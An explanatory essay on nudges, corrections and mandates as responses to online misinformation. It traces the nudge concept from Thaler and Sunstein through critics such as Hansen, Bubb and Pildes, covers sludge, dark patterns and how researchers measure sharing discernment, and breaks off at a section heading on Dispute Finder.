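# Nudging online behaviour: how choice-preserving interventions compare with mandates and real-time corrections

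## 2003 to 2008: Thaler and Sunstein define the nudge

A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that steers people towards one option and leaves the others open. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, developed the idea at the University of Chicago in two 2003 articles and named it in a 2008 book. Governments applied it to pensions, health and recycling, and social media companies later used it against misinformation. The two other tools used there are corrections, which tell people that a particular claim is false, and mandates, which require or forbid something under threat of a penalty.

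Suppose a woman is about to share a post with her friends that says boiling tap water removes lead. The post is wrong, because the lead stays behind as the water evaporates and becomes slightly more concentrated. A platform could nudge her by showing a small screen that asks whether she would like to open the article first. She could still share the post with one more tap, but the screen would teach her nothing about lead. A platform could instead correct the post by adding the facts about boiling and a link to a health authority beneath it, leaving the share button unchanged. Under a mandate, a legislature might order platforms to delete false health advice within a day and fine those that do not, in which case she would probably never see the post.

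These tools overlap more than they appear to in the example. She can read the correction and share the post anyway, so a correction may leave her just as free as a nudge does. The legislature could also order platforms to show the small screen, which would be a mandate for the company and a nudge for her, so anyone comparing the tools has to keep track of whose choice is affected.

### From a cafeteria line to a book

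Thaler and Sunstein (2003) wrote *Libertarian Paternalism* for economists, many of whom regarded "paternalistic" as a term of abuse. They called a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off, and libertarian if everyone remains free to choose otherwise. They argued that companies and governments may steer people towards their own welfare as long as they preserve that freedom. The 2003 articles were not about the internet.

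Their main example is a company cafeteria whose director finds that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange the trays to make her customers best off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. Hardly anyone would defend the last two. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), the longer companion article for lawyers, added the option that an opponent of paternalism would want, which is to give customers whatever they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argued that this option may not exist. If people pick whatever comes early in the line, they have no settled preference for the director to discover and copy. She has to put the trays in some order, and any order will influence somebody.

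The argument that influence is inevitable is sound where somebody must choose an arrangement, but its admirers sometimes apply it more widely. Thaler and Sunstein saw this limit themselves. They also considered moving the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up and fetch one. A cafeteria doesn't have to do this, and they called it more intrusive. They defended it on the separate ground that some diners would welcome help in resisting a cake they would eat if it were in front of them, and they accepted it so long as the desserts were not hard to find and no choice was forbidden. The same distinction applies to social media. A platform has to show posts in some order, so the designers of a feed cannot avoid influencing what people read. But a platform doesn't have to put a screen in front of the share button, so if it adds one, it needs a reason beyond the claim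 that influence is inevitable.

Thaler and Sunstein's main evidence that small arrangements matter came from retirement savings. Most American employers asked new staff to fill in a form if they wanted to join the company's savings plan, but some enrolled everyone who did not opt out. In the case they cite, automatic enrolment raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 percent, although the information and the freedom to leave were the same. Requiring staff to tick yes or no gave a result in between. Thaler and Sunstein suggested that employees may read the default as a recommendation, or may simply not get round to changing it. A second scheme invited workers to commit part of each future raise to savings. Those who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years, but they had volunteered to save more.

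Thaler and Sunstein suggested that planners who cannot fully weigh costs and benefits decide which way to steer people by copying what most would choose if asked, making everyone choose explicitly, or picking the arrangement from which the fewest people opt out. Counting opt-outs is the easiest of these methods to apply to a platform, but probably the least reliable. Users may leave a ranked feed on because they like it, or because of the same inertia that makes defaults powerful.

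Misinformation is also a poor fit for libertarian paternalism, which is about a person's own good, because the woman who shares the post about lead mostly endangers her friends. The article for lawyers used the term "libertarian benevolence" for the use of defaults and framing to help vulnerable third parties. Much of the case for nudging people away from false posts is an argument for libertarian benevolence, even when its supporters describe it as paternalism.

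Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* came out in 2008. The behavioural scientist Pelle Guldborg Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, traces the word to an editor who turned the manuscript down. Thaler and Sunstein opened with the cafeteria again, now run by an invented director of school meals. They called her a choice architect, someone who organises the setting in which other people decide, and called the setting the choice architecture. In 2003 they had wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible, but in 2008 the standard became whether people are better off as judged by themselves. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) still treats healthy food placed prominently in the cafeteria line as the archetypal nudge.

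A revised *Final Edition* followed in 2021. Thaler and Sunstein say in its preface that the first four chapters, which contain the framework, had hardly changed. They added a chapter on "smart disclosure", the release of information in a form that software can search and compare, and another on sludge, friction that makes good decisions harder. They also introduced personalised defaults and curation, conceded that nudges alone cannot solve climate change, and rewrote their chapter on organ donation because so many readers thought they supported presumed consent, which they oppose. A World Economic Forum (2021) interview with both men describes a nudge as an intervention that steers people in a particular direction while keeping their freedom of choice.

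### The definition, clause by clause

Under the 2008 definition, a nudge is any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Each condition excludes different interventions, and each raises a different difficulty online.

"Any aspect of the choice architecture" is very broad. On a social network it covers the order of posts, the size of the share button, the number of taps between reading and reposting, the default answer to a privacy question and the counter of likes. It also covers unintended effects. In the book, employers who pay staff every two weeks nudge them into saving more, whether or not they mean to, because two months of the year bring three pay cheques. By this definition, an engineer who moves the share button to make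 room for something else may have nudged millions of people without noticing.

The alteration has to be predictable, so the designer should be able to expect a shift in a known direction across many users, even if some do not respond. On a strict reading, the definition therefore depends on results, and a reminder that everyone scrolls past is only an attempted nudge. Most researchers do not apply the definition this strictly and speak of nudges that fail.

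A nudge must leave every option available. Thaler and Sunstein contrasted putting fruit at eye level, which is a nudge, with banning junk food, which is not. People still confuse the two. When Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, moved in 2012 to stop the sale of large sugary drinks, he called the measure a nudge, and Thaler replied on Twitter that a ban is the opposite of one. By the same test, an intervention on a post is a nudge only if the reader can still open, believe and share the post.

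A nudge may not significantly change economic incentives. This condition rests on a contrast between "Econs", the perfectly rational beings of economics textbooks, and "Humans". A tax on candy makes an Econ buy less of it. Moving the candy to a lower shelf makes Humans buy less but does not affect an Econ, so the move is a nudge and the tax is not. A platform that pays users for accurate posts, or cuts the advertising income of accounts that spread false ones, is changing incentives rather than nudging.

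Finally, a nudge has to be easy and cheap to avoid. Thaler and Sunstein acknowledged in a footnote that some nudges require mental effort, and they accepted this only where the effort is small, but they gave no threshold. One extra tap surely still counts as a nudge, and a ten-second wait probably does. A form in which the user must justify each share would not, although it forbids nothing and costs no money. People will disagree about cases between the tap and the form.

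### How nudges work on a screen

Researchers call the online version digital nudging. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI programs that operate software, describes it as changing elements of an interface, such as default settings or the highlighting of an option. *What Is a Nudge?*, an article on BehavioralEconomics.com, reproduces a list of examples from Sunstein that starts with defaults and with ease and convenience.

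Defaults are the best-known nudge. People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, partly because keeping it takes no effort or thought. If an app opens on a company-ranked feed, most users will read that feed, even if a list of the newest posts is two taps away. The same holds for autoplaying videos.

Salience means making something stand out. The book's famous example is Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam, where management had a fly etched into the urinals and staff measured 80 percent less spillage. Online, a platform might print the source's name and the story's age in large type above the headline, so that readers who would not have checked the date notice that an alarming story is six years old.

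Reminders help with limited memory and attention. A dentist's text message, for example, reminds patients of an appointment they already made. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, apply similar reasoning to sharing. They argue that people share a meaningful part of the misinformation they pass on because they are not thinking about accuracy at that moment, so a message that brings accuracy to mind can improve what they share without judging any particular post. Psychologists call such a message an accuracy prompt.

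Social-norm nudges use information about what others do. Hotels have increased towel reuse by telling guests that most guests reuse theirs, and online shops have used similar messages to sell greener products. A platform could tell users on the share screen that most people who shared the article opened it first, if that were true. The study of AI agents classes defaults as nudges that bypass reflection, while a social norm gives people something to reflect on, so not every nudge works without the user's awareness.

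A designer can also remove effort, for example by putting a link to the original source one tap away, or add it, as the cafeteria director did by moving the desserts. Added effort is called friction, and the screen that delayed the woman with the post about lead is an example. The delay gives her time to reconsider, but it may also just put her off sharing, and a fall in sharing could result from either.

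### Sorting the measures that platforms use

The table applies the 2008 conditions to seven generic measures, from the standpoint of a user who might read or share a false post. None of the measures changes what that user pays or earns, so the table has no column for the condition about economic incentives.

| Measure | What the user can still do | Effort needed to avoid it | Nudge under the 2008 definition? | Correction? |
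|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default feed with an alternative in the settings | See the same posts in another order | A few taps, if the setting is easy to find | Yes | No |
| Prompt before sharing | Share | One tap | Yes | Only if it describes the claim as false |
| Warning label on a post | Read and share | None | Yes | Yes, if it describes the claim as false or misleading |
| Cover over a post that the user clicks away | Read and share after opening it | One click per post | Yes | Depends on the wording of the cover |
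| Down-ranking | Find the post by searching or on the author's page | Small for those who know about it | Disputed | No |
| Removal | Nothing on that platform | Unavoidable there | No | No |
| Correction beside a post | Read, ignore or share | None | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes |

Removing the post is clearly a mandate within that service if the company also suspends accounts that keep putting it back, because it is then enforcing a rule with a penalty. This is true even if no government is involved.

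Down-ranking is harder to classify. The company forbids nothing and leaves the post online, but it shows the post to fewer people, and users can hardly look for a post they don't know exists. The 2003 test for the desserts was whether diners could find them easily, and a down-ranked post often fails that test. Down-ranking may also cost the author money if their income depends on views. Psychologists do not usually class it as a nudge. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, classes the demotion of misinformation by search platforms as a system-level measure and nudges as individual-level ones. The system-level category seems to suit down-ranking better, though the company influences what people read in much the same way as it does with a default feed.

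The most important hard case is the warning label. A reader can easily ignore a label, and it takes away no option, so if labels predictably reduce sharing, they meet every condition for a nudge. But a label with the words "false information" is also a correction, because it tells the reader that a claim is false. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* combines the two ideas when it recommends "informative nudging labels" for misleading posts, with links to reliable information on the subject. The correction beside the post about lead is also both, since the woman can easily skip it and, if it works, it changes what she does.

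Anastasia Kozyreva and her colleagues reviewed 81 studies and sorted measures against misinformation into nine types, a scheme widely used in the field. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists the types on a companion site, including friction, accuracy prompts, social norms, warning labels and debunking. According to The Communication Initiative, a network that summarises research on communication and development, the types fall into broader groups by target. Nudges target behaviour, refutations target beliefs and a third group targets competences, though a measure may belong to more than one group. The competence group includes boosts, such as lessons in checking a source. According to the handbook chapter *Interventions to combat misinformation*, boosts differ from nudges because they improve people's ability to choose without changing their surroundings.

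Sorting measures by target is sensible, but it still leaves the difficulty of deciding what each measure targets. Designers may intend a label to change beliefs and find that it changes only sharing, or the reverse. This is one reason nudges and corrections are hard to compare directly, since the same label can count as either.

### Hansen's objection

Hansen made the fullest complaint about the definition itself in 2016. He observed that Thaler and Sunstein had mostly said what a nudge is not and left the rest to examples. People therefore disagreed about whether particular interventions were nudges, and neither side could show the other to be wrong.

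Incentives were one source of confusion. In the literature, a five-cent charge on a plastic bag counts as a nudge and a tax does not, which leaves the status of a five-dollar charge unclear. Limiting the clause to economic incentives also makes the definition too broad. Hansen follows the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who had pointed out that pain and penalties influence rational people as well. Read literally, the definition would count a powerful electric shock as a nudge if it cost the victim no money.

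Changes to the set of options were also hard to classify. If a man is eating cake and you offer him sandwiches, which he prefers, his behaviour changes in a perfectly rational way, and Hansen does not want to call that a nudge. But a shopper might be choosing between a laptop with 300 gigabytes of storage for $400 and one with 200 gigabytes for $300. If the shop adds a third with 250 gigabytes for $450, which nobody should want, more shoppers buy the $400 laptop because it now looks good by comparison. An Econ would ignore the third laptop, so Hansen counts adding it as a nudge. He also counts removing it as a nudge, even though that takes away an option.

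He proposed basing the definition on the contrast between Humans and Econs. In his version, a nudge is an attempt to influence people's judgment, choice or behaviour in a predictable way. Such attempts are possible because limits, biases, routines and habits keep people from acting rationally in their own declared interest, and they work by making use of those same limits and biases. A nudge therefore does not depend on forbidding relevant options, changing incentives, or providing facts or rational arguments. The definition also excludes accidental influences, because a nudge must be an attempt by someone, whose motives may be good, bad or commercial.

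For misinformation, the exclusion of facts and arguments matters most. Sunstein had written that providing information "is certainly a nudge". Hansen disagrees because information would also influence an Econ, though he accepts that a libertarian paternalist may use it. By his definition, the sentence about boiling and lead is not a nudge, but its red border and its position directly above the share button may be, because they work through salience. Hansen similarly separates the information in a dentist's reminder from the prominence someone gives it. This distinction is useful for studying warning labels because it separates the effect of what readers learn from the effect of a red border that makes them stop.

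If the definition depends on what the user knew or was thinking about, nobody can classify a measure just by looking at it. An on-screen label saying that boiling leaves lead in the water informs someone who never knew this and reminds someone who knew but wasn't thinking about it, so it would be a nudge for one of them and not for the other. Under the 2008 wording, an observer can settle most cases by checking what the user can still do and how many taps it takes, which is an advantage when judging whether a measure respects people's freedom.

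The definition is still disputed. Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, separates the concept entirely from libertarian paternalism and counts as nudges only measures that appear to rely primarily on behavioural processes, which again excludes ordinary disclosure of information. Oliver (2025), in *Clarifying by declassifying*, blames advocates of nudging for stretching a coherent but limited idea, and would rather drop the buzzwords. Most work on platforms uses "nudge" in roughly the broad 2008 sense, which does little harm if one remembers that a label can be both a nudge and a correction.

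### Sludge and dark patterns

The 2008 definition does not require good intentions. A company's pre-ticked box that signs customers up for daily advertising meets every condition, because customers can untick it for free and many will leave it ticked. Thaler used to sign copies of the book with "nudge for good", and Hansen remarks that the phrase would be pointless if nudges were good by definition.

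Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, an editorial in *Science*, called the bad sort of nudge "sludge". In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he described its two features as "friction and bad intentions". The usual example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a telephone call to cancel. *Has the world changed since Nudge?*, a review of the *Final Edition* of *Nudge*, notes that Thaler and Sunstein credit the word "sludge" to Cait Lamberton and Ben Castleman.

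Others define sludge without requiring bad intentions. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", such as paperwork that keeps people from benefits they are entitled to, which an office can create through carelessness. Frolov (2026), in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*, emphasises frictions that people themselves experience as excessive. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* reserves "nudge" for measures that make an action easier.

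Whether a pause before sharing counts as a nudge or as sludge depends on which of these definitions is used. If a nudge has to reduce friction, the pause is not a nudge and looks more like sludge. On Thaler's account, it is sludge only if the platform has bad intentions. On Sunstein's, it is sludge if the delay is excessive or unjustified. Sunstein's test seems the most useful of the three because it separates a two-second pause on a doubtful post from a two-minute pause on every post. Frolov's emphasis suggests that users and designers may disagree about whether a given pause is a nudge or sludge.

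Dark patterns, which some now call deceptive patterns, are interface designs that lead users into choices they did not intend or would not make if they understood them, generally for the company's benefit. The British designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010. Dark patterns and sludge overlap, and requiring a phone call to cancel is an example of both. A pre-ticked box is a dark pattern but not sludge in Thaler's sense, because it involves no friction. Some dark patterns, such as disguised advertisements, work by making the wrong action too easy. A long, badly written form that deceives nobody is sludge in Sunstein's sense but not a dark pattern.

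### What researchers measure

To find out whether any of these measures works, researchers first have to decide what it should change, because believing a claim and sharing it are separate things. The woman might share the post about lead because it sounds helpful, without asking herself whether it is true, and somebody else might firmly believe it and never share anything. A pause before sharing can work completely without changing beliefs, whereas a correction is meant first of all to change them. A study that reports only one of the two outcomes may make either tool look better than it is.

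It also matters whether researchers record what people do or what they say they would do. In a survey experiment, participants see a set of test posts, a randomly chosen group also sees the nudge or correction, and everyone then rates how likely they would be to share each post. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) uses stated sharing intentions, while the company whose prompt the researchers imitated had counted actual reposts. Surveys let researchers control what people see and make it easy to ask about belief. But answering questions about sharing in a paid study is not much like scrolling through a phone in everyday life, and people may guess what the researcher hopes to find. Field experiments measure behaviour on a real platform and avoid much of this, but they usually provide less information about what users believed and often need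 the company's cooperation.

A relative reduction can mislead when the original rate is left out. If a prompt lowers the share rate for false posts from 30 to 25 percent, the rate falls by 5 percentage points, or about 17 percent of its original value. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 percent is also a relative reduction of about 17 percent, but it is only a tenth of a percentage point.

A lower share rate for false posts does not by itself show that a measure succeeded, because the measure may have discouraged sharing in general. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, therefore recommend measuring discernment, the average rating for true items minus the average rating for false ones. For sharing, this is the share rate for true posts minus the share rate for false posts.

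Suppose that people who see no prompt share 35 percent of the true posts in a test and 30 percent of the false ones. Their sharing discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 5 points. People who see the prompt share 34 percent of the true posts and 25 percent of the false ones, which raises discernment by 4 points, to 9. A cruder prompt that lowers sharing to 30 percent of true posts and 25 percent of false ones reduces false sharing by just as much but leaves discernment at 5. Anyone who looked only at the false posts would rate the two prompts equal.

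A discernment score can also hide a failure to reduce the sharing of false posts. A measure that left the sharing rate for false posts at 30 percent and raised the rate for true ones to 39 percent would also score 9. Guay and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the effects on true and false items separately as a second step.

Guay and colleagues also point out that subtracting one rate from the other gives a lost true share the same weight as a prevented false one. On a real platform, true posts far outnumber false ones, yet according to Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024), in *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence*, participants in most nudge studies see equal amounts of each. Suppose people see 10,000 posts, half of them false, with the better of the two invented prompts. The prompt prevents 250 false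 shares and 50 true ones. If only 500 of the posts are false, it prevents 25 false shares and 95 true ones, but its discernment score is the same. Whether the prompt is worth using then depends on how much harm a false share does compared with the good a true one does, and Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state their answer before they run the experiment.

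## 2008 to 2016: The argument over nudges and mandates

Nudging soon became government policy. Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team to try out nudges in public services, and Sunstein spent part of Barack Obama's presidency running the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Some critics thought officials should not steer people's decisions at all, while others thought officials who could see people making costly mistakes should do more than steer them. These critics mostly had pensions and credit cards in mind, but both objections also apply to false posts online.

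### Why Sunstein preferred nudges to shoves

In *Nudges vs. Shoves*, Sunstein (2014) gave five reasons to preserve freedom of choice even when people make predictable mistakes that a government could forbid. He granted that this might seem an odd response to evidence of bad choices.

People differ, so a rule that suits most of them will hurt some others. A compulsory savings rate is bad for a worker who has an expensive debt to pay off first, whereas automatic enrolment lets that worker opt out. Officials also know too little, and a mistaken nudge tends to do less damage than a mistaken mandate because people can ignore it. Well-organised private groups may persuade officials to write a rule in their favour, and the freedom to decline protects everyone else. Sunstein's remaining reasons would apply even to a wise rule. People suffer a loss when someone takes a choice away from them, and Sunstein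 thought it might sometimes be severe. Many also value freedom of choice for its own sake, so a government that wants to treat them with dignity has to respect it.

He saw a strong argument for a mandate if it would do more for people's welfare than any alternative, and he asked only that officials look at gentler measures first. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2013) argued that American regulators can already compel people in most areas where they might nudge them, so someone who defeats a proposed nudge may end up with a mandate.

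Sunstein's worries about ignorance and capture seem to me stronger for speech than for pensions. An official who sets a savings rate can be wrong about a worker's circumstances, but one who orders platforms to delete false health advice has to be both right about medicine and honest, because a government could use the power to define falsehood to silence its critics.

The same worries apply to whoever designs the nudge. In *Nudge, Choice Architecture, and Libertarian Paternalism* (2010), a review of Thaler and Sunstein's 2008 book, the legal scholar Pierre Schlag complained that they had studied the errors of ordinary people and paid little attention to those of the experts who would correct them. Experts may have biases of their own, including some that come from being experts. Sunstein answered in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016) that the fallibility of designers is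 a central reason to prefer nudges. This is a good answer as long as people really can decline the nudge.

### Bubb and Pildes: too weak and too strong

*Nudges vs. Shoves* was a reply to *How Behavioral Economics Trims Its Sails and Why* (Bubb and Pildes, 2014). Bubb and Pildes were law professors at New York University, and Ryan Bubb had worked for Sunstein at the White House. They thought it would be surprising if evidence that individual choice fails implied a turn towards tools that preserve choice. In their title, they accused behavioural economists of holding back from mandates that the field's own findings might support. They suggested that nudges were attractive partly because both American parties could accept them.

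They argued that nudges are often too weak, for reasons that behavioural economists themselves discovered. They also argued that some nudges are much stronger than they look. Many people never change a default, so for them it works as a mandate while keeping the "formality of choice".

Bubb and Pildes took their main evidence from automatic enrolment, Thaler and Sunstein's leading example. In an interview with their university, NYU Law (2014), Bubb and Pildes accepted that more workers now joined savings plans. But most companies had set the automatic contribution at 3 percent of salary, and many workers who would have chosen to save much more stayed at that rate. Bubb called the policy "a stunning failure" because the total amount saved had fallen. In their article, he and Pildes wrote more cautiously that automatic enrolment might so far have made the problem worse.

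Automatic enrolment can raise participation in a savings plan and still lower average saving. Suppose that 49 of 100 workers on equal pay join when they have to fill in a form, and that they save 7 percent of their pay. The average across all 100 is 3.4 percent. With automatic enrolment 86 are in the plan, but if they all stay at the default rate of 3 percent, the average falls to 2.6 percent. The 7 percent is invented, but the participation figures are those Thaler and Sunstein cited as a success.

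Orszag, who had been Obama's budget director, and Sunstein replied in a Bloomberg column that a low contribution rate is a reason for "smarter nudging, not for coercion". Employers could raise the rate automatically as pay rose, unless the worker objected. In 2012, 71 percent of plans with automatic enrolment had this feature, up from 50 percent in 2009. Employers were therefore improving the design, but these figures don't measure how much workers saved. Orszag and Sunstein had better evidence from Denmark, where most of the money saved through automatic enrolment was new saving, while 99 percent of the contributions made in response to tax incentives would have been saved anyway.

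I think Orszag and Sunstein were right about the savings rate, which a better default can fix. They did not address the complaint that defaults can be disguised mandates. Sunstein's case for nudges relies on people being able to ignore bad ones, but the more reliably people stay with a default, the less that ability protects them.

Defaults can also fail because they are too easy to leave. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis looked beyond pensions to areas such as overdraft cover and found that people do not always stick with the defaults the law sets. Those who opt out may be the ones who would have gained most by staying. A platform that puts a screen in front of the share button could have the same problem if the users who tap straight through it are the ones who share the most false posts.

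### A worked example

A hypothetical example helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an option would leave 80 out of 100 people better off by 10 units each and the other 20 worse off by 30 units each, and nobody will take it unless an official intervenes.

If she makes the option compulsory, the 80 people who benefit gain 800 and the 20 who lose by it lose 600, so the net gain is 200. Suppose she nudges instead, and 60 of the 80 take the option, the other 20 never get round to it, and all 20 who would lose by it decline. The net gain is then 600. The nudge does better, even though it fails with a quarter of the people it could have helped, because the people the option would hurt don't take it.

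This result assumes that people who would be worse off will notice and decline, which Bubb and Pildes doubted. If the nudge is a default and 14 of those 20 people stay in it out of inertia, they lose 420 between them, and the total drops to 180, slightly worse than the mandate.

The mandate does better than the nudge that works as intended if each person who takes the option also spares other people a harm of 20. The mandate brings in all 100 people, which adds 2,000 and makes its total 2,200. The nudge brings in 60, which adds 1,200 and makes its total 1,800. The effects on the people choosing are the same as before, and the 20 who lose by the option still lose 30 each under the mandate, but each person the nudge fails to move now leaves someone else exposed to harm.

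| Effect on other people of each person who takes the option | Mandate (100 take it) | Nudge (60 take it) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 |
| Spares them 10 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Spares them 20 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Costs them 20 | −1,800 | −600 |

The two tools do equally well when the harm to others is 10 per person. At 20, a more effective nudge could still do better than the mandate. If it moved 74 of the 80 people, the total would be 2,220. The example therefore doesn't support a general rule that harm to others calls for a mandate, because the better tool depends on how large the harm is and how many people the nudge moves.

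In the bottom row, the official has made a mistake, for instance by suppressing a health warning that turns out to be true, and the mandate does three times as much damage as the nudge. If she knows she is in one of the last two rows but not which, the mandate is the better choice only when she is more than 75 percent sure that the option spares people harm. This is Sunstein's point about limited knowledge, and it still holds when other people are at risk.

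### When the harm falls on other people

Sharing a falsehood belongs mostly in the lower half of that table, so it fits libertarian paternalism badly. The people at risk from the post about lead are the woman's friends. She presumably doesn't want to poison them, so a prompt that gets her to check the claim also serves her own wishes. But the case for slowing her down would hardly change if she didn't care. A user who spreads false cures for money gains from sharing, so the nudge makes him worse off by his own standards.

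Thaler and Sunstein never claimed that nudges were enough to prevent harm to third parties, and in the final edition of *Nudge* they conceded that nudges were not enough to address climate change. In *Nudges vs. Shoves*, Sunstein remarked that nobody thinks nudges are a sufficient answer to violent crime, and he gave air pollution as a case where coercion has a standard justification. He wrote that when a nudge is meant to reduce an externality, a cost that one person imposes on another, the choice of policy depends on costs and benefits, and "mandates, and not merely nudges, might turn out to be justified". By his reasoning, supporting rules against dangerous falsehoods is consistent with the theory of nudging.

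Sunstein did attach conditions, in an exchange with the scholars Guala and Mittone, who wanted to base nudging entirely on protecting other people. They doubted that anyone can say what is good for a man whose younger self enjoys overeating and whose older self suffers for it. They thought it safer to nudge him because irresponsible people cost others money, or because others will feel a duty to rescue him later. Sunstein answered that the cost has to be real. Smokers who die young, for example, may save other people money overall. He also thought that appealing to a duty of rescue would justify too much. Citizens might feel obliged to intervene when a woman becomes a poor poet or joins an unpopular religion, but he argued that this feeling gives them no right to steer her away from either.

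The same conditions make sense for posts. A false claim that boiling removes lead can injure a child, but one about a film star's height injures nobody. Widespread disapproval of a post does not show that it does harm. Anyone proposing a mandate needs to show what the particular kind of falsehood does to the people who believe it, which is much harder than showing that it is false.

Schlag had a related doubt about nudging. He found it hard to fault where an institution has already decided to provide a service, such as a cafeteria or a pension plan, and only has to arrange the options. It works less well, he argued, where people's interests conflict. On a social network, the person sharing, the people reading and the company selling advertisements may want different things, and no arrangement of the share button will suit all of them. He also observed that what nudges one person may compel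 another, as when a law orders platforms to show their users a warning.

### Manipulation and agency

Other critics accepted that nudges leave every option open but still objected to them. The philosophers Hausman and Welch argued in 2010 that steering people by exploiting flaws in their reasoning, instead of giving them reasons, takes away some of their control over their own deliberation. On this view, a nudge may in one respect be worse than an order, because people can see an order and argue against it. In a 2014 essay, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron framed the worry as one about dignity, asking what becomes of "the self-respect we invest in our own willed actions" when other people arrange so many of our choices for our benefit.

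Sunstein replied in several articles. In *Nudges Do Not Undermine Human Agency* (2016), he argued that people always choose in a setting that someone or something has arranged, and that they keep their agency when nudged because they can refuse. He concluded that anyone worried about agency should worry first about mandates and bans. He compared many nudges to a GPS, which suggests a route to a destination the driver has picked and imposes no penalty for ignoring it.

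The point that people can refuse a nudge does not really answer Hausman and Welch, who granted that the options remain and were concerned with how people reach a decision. Sunstein is more convincing when he distinguishes between kinds of nudge. He wrote that an objection to default rules may not apply to warnings or reminders. A warning gives people something to think about, so it is hard to see how it weakens their control over their thinking, whereas a default can work on people who never think about it. He agreed with the philosopher Chris Mills that the threat to autonomy is much smaller when opting out is easy and designers are open about what they are doing, and that the threat is real when designers do not respect people's own aims.

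Sunstein asked Americans whether election officials should list the incumbent politician first on every ballot, and 53 percent approved. He thought they were wrong and wrote that people should regard an attempt to exploit the effects of order as manipulative. But the cafeteria director exploits the effects of order too. The difference presumably lies in her purpose and in what is at stake, since she wants her customers to be healthy and the ballot would help whoever already holds power. A feed is also ordered, and most users cannot see how the ranking works or whom it favours. The charge of manipulation is therefore more serious against a ranked feed than against a screen that asks a user to open an article before sharing it. It is weakest against a plain correction, which gives the reader a reason.

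A nudge that works only because people do not notice it should stop working once they are told about it. Sunstein reviewed the early evidence and concluded that disclosure does not generally make nudges less effective, partly because most of them are already in plain view. He cautioned, however, that there were preliminary signs of reactance, the tendency to push back against pressure, with certain nudges. In a later article on misconceptions about nudging, Sunstein wrote that nudges "always" respect agency but are only "generally" transparent. He thereby conceded that some nudges are covert, the kind Hausman and Welch had most reason to object to.

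### Which nudges people accept

In *Do People Like Nudges?*, Sunstein (2016) described 34 nudges to a nationally representative sample of 563 Americans, and majorities approved of 22 of them. Support was 87 percent for calorie labels in chain restaurants, 85 percent for a government campaign against distracted driving that used graphic stories and images, and 74 percent for graphic warnings on cigarette packets. He included a tendentious campaign about obesity because he expected people to reject it as manipulative, but 57 percent favoured it. Most people opposed subliminal advertising against smoking and overeating, though 41 percent supported it.

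People objected to nudges when they thought the aim was illegitimate. Only 26 percent accepted a rule that would register voters as Democrats unless they said otherwise, and most Democrats opposed it. People also objected to nudges that went against the interests or values of most of those affected. While 58 percent approved of automatically giving a wife her husband's surname, with the right to refuse, only 24 percent approved of giving a husband his wife's surname on the same terms. People also disliked losing money through inattention. Only 27 percent approved of an automatic 50-dollar donation to the Red Cross on the tax return, which anyone could cancel.

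In a separate online survey of 309 people, Sunstein compared nudges with mandates that had the same goal. A savings plan had 69 percent support when people could opt out and 19 percent when they could not. The figures were 77 and 43 percent for safe-sex education, and 56 and 24 percent for teaching about intelligent design. Sunstein concluded that most people have no opinion about nudges in general and judge each one by its purpose, but that many object to mandates as such. He expected them to make exceptions for mandates that prevent harm to others, as criminal law does, but he did not test this.

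His results also show that people distinguish between compelling a person and compelling a company. In the main survey, 71 percent supported a federal law that would force large employers to enrol their staff automatically, as long as the staff could opt out, only 9 points less than the support for merely encouraging employers to do so. The 71 percent and 19 percent figures come from different samples, so the difference between them is not a precise measure, but it is very wide. Like the enrolment law, a law that makes platforms show prompts or labels compels companies and leaves individuals free to choose.

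Surveys elsewhere produced broadly similar results. Hagman and three colleagues questioned 952 people in Sweden and the United States, and strong majorities in both countries approved of most of the nudges they tested. A narrow majority of Americans rejected two defaults that over 60 percent of Swedes accepted, one for organ donation and one for a fee to offset the carbon from a flight. Sunstein also reported very similar views in Britain, Germany, France and Italy, and somewhat less support in Denmark and Hungary.

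Sunstein acknowledged that approval in a survey does not answer the philosophers' objections. Brief questions that leave out costs may also overstate support for a policy. None of the 34 nudges he asked about concerned false posts. The closest was an imagined campaign by a new president to persuade people that criticising his decisions is unpatriotic, which 77 percent rejected. Support for a nudge falls when people suspect the motives behind it, so acceptance of a warning label on a political post may depend on who people think wrote the label.

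## 2010 to 2013: Experiments in which corrections failed or backfired

Around 2010, engineers were building tools that put corrections next to false claims on web pages, assuming that most readers would accept them. Researchers in political science and communication ran experiments in which some readers did not accept the corrections. In two of these experiments, conservatives who read a correction believed the false claim more than conservatives who had not seen it.

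### Dispute Finder and the case for correcting at once

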